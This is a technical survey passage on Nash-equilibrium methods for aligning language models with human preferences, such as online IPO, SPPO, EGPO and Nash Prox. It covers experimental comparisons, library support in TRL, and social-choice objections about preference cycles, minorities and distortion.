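*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* also reports an experiment on summarising news articles. The team trained a 770-million-parameter policy using 3-billion-parameter preference and reward models, which were trained on comparisons of Reddit summaries. They ran each method with three random seeds and had PaLM 2 compare the results, using 2,000 prompts for each comparison.

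| Opponent | Online IPO preferred | IPO-MD preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 60.8% | 60.0% |
| Online SLiC | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 62.1% | 60.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on a reward model | 79.1% | 77.8% |

Online IPO beat IPO-MD 51.5% of the time, which is within the variation between seeds. The last row probably overstates the gap, because the team chose the other methods' settings and checkpoints, from runs of up to 30,000 steps, by how well they did against one fixed reinforcement learning checkpoint. The team had chosen that checkpoint by comparing runs at 10,000 steps with the starting model.

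Online IPO's tie with IPO-MD raises doubt about whether the mixture helps. In the NLHF paper, a policy trained with a mixture weight of 0.125 beat one trained with pure self-play 59% of the time. Here, online IPO, which is self-play in expectation, did as well as IPO-MD without a mixture. Since online IPO and Nash-MD-PG are close in theory, the 62.1% result must come from noisier gradients, the mixture or the tuning, but the experiment does not separate these. The paper notes that it tested only one task and one small model.

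### SPO, SPPO, direct Nash optimisation and INPO

The equilibrium predates NLHF. Dudík and colleagues proposed it in 2015, under the name "von Neumann winner", for algorithms that learn from comparisons between pairs of actions. Later methods that look for the same equilibrium may therefore not have been influenced by Munos and colleagues. The clearest example is self-play preference optimisation (SPO), by Swamy and colleagues, which appeared in January 2024, about five weeks after the NLHF preprint. It draws on the same older theory, so the two teams probably worked in parallel.

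SPO samples several responses from the current policy and rewards each according to the share of the others it beats. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can then use this reward. Unlike the other methods here, SPO also covers tasks with a sequence of decisions. Its game has no reference policy.

The other three methods came out between April and July 2024, after NLHF. Direct Nash optimisation, by Rosset and colleagues, works in rounds. Each round collects responses from the latest policy, has a strong model judge them, and trains the policy on the resulting pairs with a contrastive loss like DPO's. This takes less compute than a policy-gradient method that needs fresh samples at every step.

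SPPO, by Wu and colleagues, has almost the same name as SPO and the same kind of guarantee, but it uses a squared loss. Each round multiplies a response's probability by the exponential of its win rate against the current policy. The loss fits this change for each response separately, whereas IPO's loss fits only the difference between two responses. This fixes one weakness of IPO, whose loss can stay the same while probability shifts to responses outside the data.

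Iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO), by Zhang and colleagues, is the closest of the four to Calandriello's work. Each round starts from the mixture of the current and reference policies, as in Nash-MD, but the opponent is the current policy. An IPO loss can fit this update, with the mixture replacing the reference and a target of η/2 for the log-ratio gap. In *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) considered INPO so similar to online IPO that they did not test it separately.

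In their idealised forms, most of these methods make the new policy proportional to a starting distribution times exp(η · P(y ≻ opponent)), and they differ only in the starting distribution and the opponent. The last column gives the guarantees from Zhou and colleagues' comparison.

| Method | Starting distribution | Opponent | What converges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Mixture with reference | The same mixture | Last policy, at rate 1/T |
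| SPO, SPPO | Current policy | Current policy | Only the average of all policies |
| INPO | Mixture with reference | Current policy | Last policy, at rate 1/T, if training stays near the reference |
| EGPO | Mixture with reference | A look-ahead policy | Last policy, at a geometric rate |

The proof for INPO assumes a condition that it does not establish. The guarantees for SPO and SPPO do not cover the last policy, which developers keep in practice.

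### Faster and steadier solvers

At each step, EGPO (the last row of the table) first computes the policy that an ordinary update against the current policy would produce. It then returns to the starting point and makes the actual update against that look-ahead policy, which damps the circling. The error is multiplied by 1 − ητ at each step, so it falls geometrically instead of as 1/T.

For language models, that rate guarantees only slow convergence, because the proof limits the step size to about 1/(2N), where N is the number of possible responses. With 1,000 responses and τ = 0.1, the bound takes about 14,000 steps to halve, and a language model has far more than 1,000 possible responses.

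Zhou and colleagues at the University of Washington, who had no part in the earlier papers, based their implementation on the link between IPO and self-play. They rewrote both EGPO and Nash-MD as gradient steps on an online IPO loss. Many earlier solvers had to minimise a separate loss at every step, which they could only do roughly. In theory, the new form requires pairs drawn uniformly from all possible responses. Most of those would be gibberish, so the team approximated uniform sampling by drawing from the current model at a high temperature.

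They tested the methods on Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, using prompts from a safety dataset. EGPO beat the reference policy about 77% of the time, compared with 73% for Nash-MD and 72% for online IPO. In direct comparisons with those two methods, it won 53% to 58% of the time. The judge was the same preference model used in training, so the result shows that EGPO optimises its target better, but not whether people would prefer its answers. They trained all methods for the same number of passes through the data, but EGPO needs two updates per step.

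Calandriello returned to the problem as second of eight authors on *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a method called Nash Prox. He and his coauthors first proved that online IPO still converges when the policy is a parameterised model with no separate entry for every response, provided the regularisation is strong enough. With weak regularisation, progress in their small experiments was uneven, and they could not say whether strong regularisation is necessary for convergence or only for their proof. They also found that online IPO's gradient matches a standard policy-gradient estimate for each sampled pair, not just on average, up to scaling and clipping.

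Nash Prox penalises the policy for moving away from a slowly updated average of its own recent weights, in addition to the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. This second penalty regularises each stage of training more strongly, which removes the condition on τ without changing the final target.

The team compared the methods on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, using a larger Gemma model as judge. Nash Prox beat online DPO 53.4% of the time and online IPO 56.3% of the time. Online DPO beat online IPO 52.8% of the time, a small but statistically significant lead. The advantage online IPO showed on summarisation in 2024 did not carry over to this larger model and broader set of prompts.

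Tiapkin and colleagues, who include some of Nash-MD's inventors, left it out of this comparison because they estimated that each configuration would take on the order of 1,000 GPU-hours, mainly because of the need to sample from the mixture. Nash-MD's guarantee depends on that sampling. Work on the theory continues with *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026), which offers another mirror-descent solver whose last policy converges. Its convergence rate adapts to the structure of the preferences, but only if the step size is chosen to suit that structure.

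### IPO-MD in safety training

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in December 2025, used IPO-MD in a different kind of game. The researchers trained two language models together at Meta. An attacker rewrites requests to mislead a defender, and the defender learns to refuse harmful requests while still helping with harmless ones. Rémi Munos, the first author of the NLHF paper, is a co-author. Their method, AdvGame, takes its way of training each player from the earlier work, but its game differs from NLHF's because the two players have separate weights and goals that are not exact opposites.

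One version uses IPO-MD's squared loss, and another combines DPO's loss with the same sampling scheme. Both replace the mixture with a running average of the model's weights, which takes much less compute to sample from. In the table of results for Qwen2.5-7B, the first three columns give the percentage of harmful prompts that succeeded, and the last gives a score for general helpfulness.

| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Arena-Hard |
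|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 | 55.5 |
| AdvGame with IPO-MD | 4.7 | 7.8 | 13.0 | 64.4 |
| AdvGame with DPO-MD | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 61.3 |
| DPO-MD without averaging | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 | 60.6 |

As in the offline comparisons, the choice between the IPO and DPO losses made little difference, and Paulus and colleagues used DPO for their main results. The sampling scheme mattered far more, with attacks on WildJailbreak succeeding nearly six times as often without the averaged model. This is some of the best evidence that generating data from a steadier policy helps, though an average of recent weights differs from Nash-MD's mixture with a fixed reference.

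### Availability in TRL

TRL has included a Nash-MD trainer since version 0.11. Hugging Face's documentation page, *Nash-MD Trainer*, lists five contributors: Calandriello, Rasul, Tiapkin, Pierre Ménard and Quentin Gallouédec. Four of them later wrote the Nash Prox paper together.

At that time the trainer's default mixture weight was 0.5. That setting only tied with RLHF in the NLHF paper's test and lost to a weight of 0.125 in 63% of comparisons, so smaller values are worth trying. Users can also supply an ordinary reward model instead of a pairwise judge. This is convenient, but a reward model cannot represent cyclic preferences, which were a main reason for using NLHF.

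Zhou and colleagues used TRL's Nash-MD trainer as one of their baselines. The model trained with it beat the reference policy 55% of the time, compared with 73% for the model trained with their own version of Nash-MD. The gap shows how much Nash-MD results depend on the implementation. It isn't evidence of a fault in TRL, because the two versions estimate the gradient differently.

After version 1 of Hugging Face's *TRL* library was released in March 2026, the library's overview page listed the Nash-MD trainer as experimental. The trainers for KTO and for PPO, the classic RLHF algorithm, were also listed as experimental, so the label is not specific to Nash learning. The DPO trainer, which includes the IPO loss, did not have this label.

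SPPO is available in the DPO trainer as the loss type `sppo_hard`. Hugging Face describes it as an approximation that treats every recorded winner as certain to win. The loss pushes the chosen response's log-ratio towards 1/(2 × beta) and the rejected one's towards −1/(2 × beta), for a gap of 1/beta. The trainer works on a fixed dataset, so a single run involves no self-play. To follow SPPO's procedure, users have to generate new pairs with the updated model, label them, and train again.

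## Objections to the Nash equilibrium as the aim of training

Nash-MD, online IPO and their successors are useful only if the equilibrium they approach is a good target for training a language model. Munos and colleagues argue that it is because, when people disagree, majority preferences can form a cycle even if each person ranks the responses consistently. In one of their examples, three people rank three responses as y3 > y1 > y2, y2 > y3 > y1 and y1 > y2 > y3. Two of the three prefer y1 to y2, two prefer y2 to y3, and two prefer y3 to y1. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, because the response with the highest score would have to beat both of the others, and each response loses to one of them.

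Their three-group example produces a cycle when the group sizes are slightly more unequal than before, at 1/3 − ε, 1/3 + ε/2 and 1/3 + ε/2 of the population with ε = 0.06. In this case, y2 beats y1 63.7% of the time, while y1 beats y3 and y3 beats y2 68.2% of the time each. In a three-way cycle, the equilibrium gives each response a probability proportional to the winning margin between the other two, so y3 gets the lowest probability because y1 and y2 are the most closely matched.

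| | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the group that favours it | 0.363 | 0.273 | 0.363 |
| Average win rate against the other two | 0.5225 | 0.4775 | 0.5 |
| Probability at the Nash equilibrium | 0.363 | 0.363 | 0.273 |
| Probability when maximising reward | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If ε turns negative, a policy that maximises reward switches from always answering y1 to always answering y2, whereas the equilibrium changes only gradually. This smoothness is an advantage because nobody can measure group sizes exactly. However, the groups are rather strange. The first prefers y2 to y1 but is indifferent between y3 and either of the others, which no consistent ranking allows, even one with ties.

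### Maximal lotteries

Without the KL penalty, the equilibrium is the maximal lottery, a voting rule that Germain Kreweras described in the 1960s and Peter Fishburn studied in 1984. The rule chooses a winner at random, with probabilities set so that no other lottery would beat it on average in pairwise votes. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves the equivalence and argues that developers should adopt the rule for its properties. The maximal lottery always selects a Condorcet winner if one exists. Adding near-copies of an option does not change the chances of the others, which matters for language models because they can word the same answer in many ways. It is also the only probabilistic rule that meets the counterparts of the conditions in Arrow's impossibility theorem, which no deterministic rule can meet all at once.

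The paper's experiments use a question about favourite colours. Two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Blue wins both of its pairwise votes by three to two, but red has the highest average win rate because everyone prefers it to green. Using 2,048 simulated comparisons, the team trained one copy of Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with RLHF and another with SPO, the self-play method. The RLHF model almost always answered red and the SPO model blue. When the team removed green, the RLHF model switched to blue, although nobody's ranking of red and blue had changed. With cyclic preferences, SPO chose each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on one. These results confirm that the algorithms behave as the theory predicts for one prompt with three possible answers.

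### How often majorities form cycles

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, argued that majority preferences among many responses almost always contain a cycle. They proved that, if no pair is tied, scores can match every majority preference if and only if there is no cycle. They then considered at least three labellers who each draw a ranking from a Luce model. In this model, a labeller fills the ranking from the top, choosing each next response with probability proportional to its weight. If the weights stay within fixed bounds, the probability of a cycle among n responses is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ depend on the bounds and the number of labellers.

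This theorem's conclusion depends on keeping the number of labellers fixed while the number of responses grows. Under a Luce model, a labeller ranks response i above response j with probability λi/(λi + λj), where λ is a response's weight. This is the Bradley–Terry model with log λ as the score, so the population as a whole has no cycles. Cycles appear only because a few labellers are a noisy sample of the population. If the weights differ and the set of responses is fixed, the cycles disappear as more people vote. A policy that randomised over the responses in such a cycle would be reproducing sampling noise.

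Real data suggest that cycles are uncommon. Among the four-response tables that Chen, He and colleagues built from HelpSteer ratings, strongly ordered ones outnumbered cyclic ones by about 42 to 1. This ratio is a rough guide because the tables come from ratings instead of head-to-head votes. Liu and colleagues report a 6% rate of cycles for three responses, but they got it by simulating every possible division of a population among the six rankings. They also cite a cycle that Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard found in a large electorate, which is evidence that cycles happen but doesn't show how often.

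None of these figures covers language-model judges, which often replace human raters. A single judge's preferences may form a cycle, but this would reflect a fault in the judge rather than disagreement between people. There would be little reason to randomise over the responses in such a cycle.

Even if cycles are rare, the equilibrium can differ from the policy that maximises a Bradley–Terry reward. The colour example has no cycle, yet the reward model scores red above the Condorcet winner. If the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, with no ties and no KL penalty, both methods always give the response with the highest score, unless the available policies are restricted. Munos and colleagues give an example with such a restriction. Three responses have scores of 0, log 9 and log 2, and the policy must make the first twice as likely as the second. Mixing the first two gives the highest average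 score, but always giving the third beats that mixture 50.5% of the time, a margin so small that it gives little reason to change methods.

### Minorities and shares of opinion

The rarity of cycles also weakens the claim that NLHF preserves diverse preferences. Liu and colleagues proved that, without ties or a KL penalty, the game has a single-response equilibrium exactly when there is a Condorcet winner, and that this equilibrium is then unique. A Condorcet winner therefore gets a probability of 1, even if only 51% of people prefer it to each alternative. There is always a Condorcet winner when preferences don't form cycles, so the rarer cycles are, the more often the minority's answer gets a probability of 0.

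Liu and colleagues answer that Condorcet winners are rare. In their Luce model with m labellers and n responses, the chance that one exists falls as n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉), ignoring logarithmic factors, which is 1/√n for three labellers and 1/n for any even number. But this result, too, is about small panels, and the population as a whole has a Condorcet winner whenever a single response has the largest weight.

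When no response beats all the others, the equilibrium gives positive probability to at least three responses, all from the Smith set, the smallest set whose members beat everything outside it. It may still exclude some members of that set. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses in a cycle, where y4 beats y1 by two to one but has zero probability at the equilibrium because it loses to the other two.

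The equilibrium probabilities also do not match the share of people who favour each answer. Suppose that 40% of people rank y1 > y2 > y3, 35% rank y2 > y3 > y1, and 25% rank y3 > y1 > y2. The equilibrium gives y1, y2 and y3 probabilities of 50%, 20% and 30%, so y2 is the least likely answer even though it is the second most popular first choice.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, asked whether a different payoff could fix this. Under the Bradley–Terry model, their target is the policy π*(y) ∝ exp(r(y)). If there are only two answers and 51% of people prefer one of them, this policy gives that answer a probability of 51%. They considered payoffs that equal a constant when both players give the same response and otherwise equal f(π*(y)/π*(y′)), where f is smooth and neither f nor the constant depends on the target or the number of responses.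 They proved that no such payoff makes every target with positive probabilities the unique equilibrium of its game. The result also rules out payoffs that are smooth transformations of the win probabilities, because under Bradley–Terry a win probability depends only on the ratio π*(y)/π*(y′).

The theorem no longer applies if the payoff may depend on the number of responses, n. A payoff of −π*(y′)/π*(y) for different responses and n − 1 for identical ones then produces the target. For a language model, however, n is enormous and unknown.

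It is also not obvious that a model should match the shares. If 80% of raters recognise the correct answer to a factual question, the model should not give a wrong one 20% of the time. The objection carries more weight for questions of opinion or taste, where the NLHF paper's appeal to diversity is also most attractive.

### What KL regularisation changes

The theorems about single responses and matching shares leave out the KL penalty, which NLHF includes. With two responses and a uniform reference policy, the regularised equilibrium gives the first a probability of σ((p − 1/2)/τ), where p is its win probability. For a 51% majority, this is 52.5% at τ = 0.1, 73% at τ = 0.01 and more than 99.9% at τ = 0.001. At τ = 0.25, the probabilities are close to the population's split unless the majority is large. The policy therefore still gives the minority's answer some of the time at ordinary regularisation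 strengths.

The minority's answer remains in the regularized equilibrium because the reference policy already gave it, not because people wanted it. If the reference gives the majority's answer 10% of the time, the equilibrium at τ = 0.1 raises that to just 10.9%. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* makes a similar complaint about RLHF, which applies equally to NLHF: the penalty leaves the model between a pretrained model with no guarantee of alignment and one that gives the response with the most wins.

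Regularisation can also get around the result of Shi and colleagues. If the payoff is the log-odds of winning and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the payoff is r(y) − r(y′), so each player maximises its own average score minus the KL penalty. With τ = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the equilibrium is exactly the target, exp(r(y)) divided by its sum. But this game is equivalent to ordinary RLHF, and no real language model has a uniform reference policy.

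The penalty brings the two methods closer in the three-group example. With a uniform reference, ε = 0.06 and τ = 0.1, the equilibrium gives the responses probabilities of about 37%, 32% and 30%, while RLHF gives 54%, 16% and 30%. Much of the remaining gap arises because RLHF uses log-odds, which near an even split change four times as fast as the probabilities used by the equilibrium. With τ raised to 0.4 to compensate, RLHF gives 38%, 28% and 33%.

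Calandriello and his coauthors kept the regularised equilibrium as their target in Nash Prox. Results for τ close to zero therefore describe a limiting case of their approach and apply less well to models trained with stronger regularisation.

### How strongly people care

Pairwise votes record which answer people prefer but not by how much. Suppose that in the colour example the three people who favour blue value it at 1 and red at 0.9, while the other two value red at 1 and blue at 0. Red then has an average value of 0.94 and blue 0.6. The equilibrium is blue, but red, which RLHF is said to choose by mistake, would please people more on average.

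Despite this objection, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) concluded in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that Nash learning does better than RLHF in the worst case. They assumed that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). A larger β means that users choose the better response more reliably. A method's distortion is the highest possible ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the policy it produces, so 1 is ideal.

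| Method | Without a KL constraint | With a KL constraint |
|---|---|---|
| NLHF | (1/2 + o(1))β | (1/2 + o(1))β |
| RLHF and DPO | Between (1 − o(1))β and O(β²) | At least e^(Ω(β)) |

The o(1) terms vanish as β grows, and e^(Ω(β)) means exponential growth in β. The distortion of RLHF and DPO may be unbounded if the two responses in a pair are not sampled independently. NLHF's distortion is the lowest that any method can guarantee from one comparison per user.

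The argument for NLHF's bound is short. Let π be the equilibrium, q the policy with the highest average utility, and W a policy's average utility. Since q cannot beat π more than half the time, 2P(π ≻ q) − 1 is at least zero. Over the possible range of utility differences, straight lines bound the logistic curve, which gives

0 ≤ 2P(π ≻ q) − 1 ≤ 2β(W(π)/4 − ℓ · W(q)), where ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β

Rearranging shows that W(q)/W(π) is at most 1/(4ℓ). At β = 5 this bound is 2.53, so the equilibrium is guaranteed to achieve only about 39% of the best average utility. The guarantee also depends on people choosing almost at random when they hardly care. If they always choose their favourite, as in the colour example, β is infinite and the guarantee is empty. Gölz and colleagues show that the result carries over from a KL constraint to a KL penalty, which makes it the theorem here closest to NLHF as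 originally proposed. It still compares only worst cases and does not predict which method would do better on ordinary data.

An average can also hide groups that do badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that NLHF's guarantee covers the population as a whole but not the groups within it. Suppose that half of users want only answer A and half want only answer B. A policy that treats all users alike gives the right answer half the time on average, whatever mix of A and B it uses. A policy that receives the user's identity as input can always give the right answer.

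Their method, GLHF, learns one policy that takes a user's group memberships into account. The groups may overlap, but developers must specify them beforehand. It gives each group the same guarantee that NLHF gives the population. In a test with human ratings of four coffees, Brodkey and colleagues trained on one simulated comparison per person and used held-out ratings to measure utility. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.28 under NLHF and 1.08 under GLHF. This objection is more basic than the one about choosing between a reward and an equilibrium, because it is about whether everyone should get answers from the same distribution.

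### Dependence on the training data

Munos and colleagues also argue that a preference model depends less than a reward model on which responses appear in its training data. Fitted rewards and DPO's optimum both change with the sampling unless preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. In the colour example, a Bradley–Terry reward model scores red highest if the data contain red, green and blue equally often. If green makes up less than a fifth of the sampled answers, the model scores blue highest, because red has fewer easy wins over green. An ideal preference model learns the same three win probabilities in both cases, so the equilibrium stays at blue.

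The claim covers only perfect models with unlimited data, which matters in practice because a hundred responses need only 100 scores but form 4,950 pairs, and a preference model has to guess the result for any pair unlike those it has seen. Brodkey and colleagues found that the amount of data such methods need depends on how the pairs are sampled. For a fixed accuracy, the number of comparisons in their bound grows with the number of pairs if the pairs are drawn uniformly, but only with the number of responses if one response in each pair comes from the current policy. Munos and colleagues themselves concede that the data matter when they justify the KL penalty partly by saying that the preference model may be more accurate near the reference policy.

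Shi and colleagues proved that some errors in the preference model are harmless. Without a KL penalty, the game still selects a Condorcet winner if the model gets every majority right and rates a response against itself at exactly 50%, even if its other percentages are wrong. Staying within the Smith set also requires that the model's two probabilities for a pair, one for each order of the responses, add up to 1. They note that several preference models in use, including the one in the NLHF paper, do not guarantee this. Developers can enforce it by querying the model in both orders and averaging the results, which doubles the number of queries.
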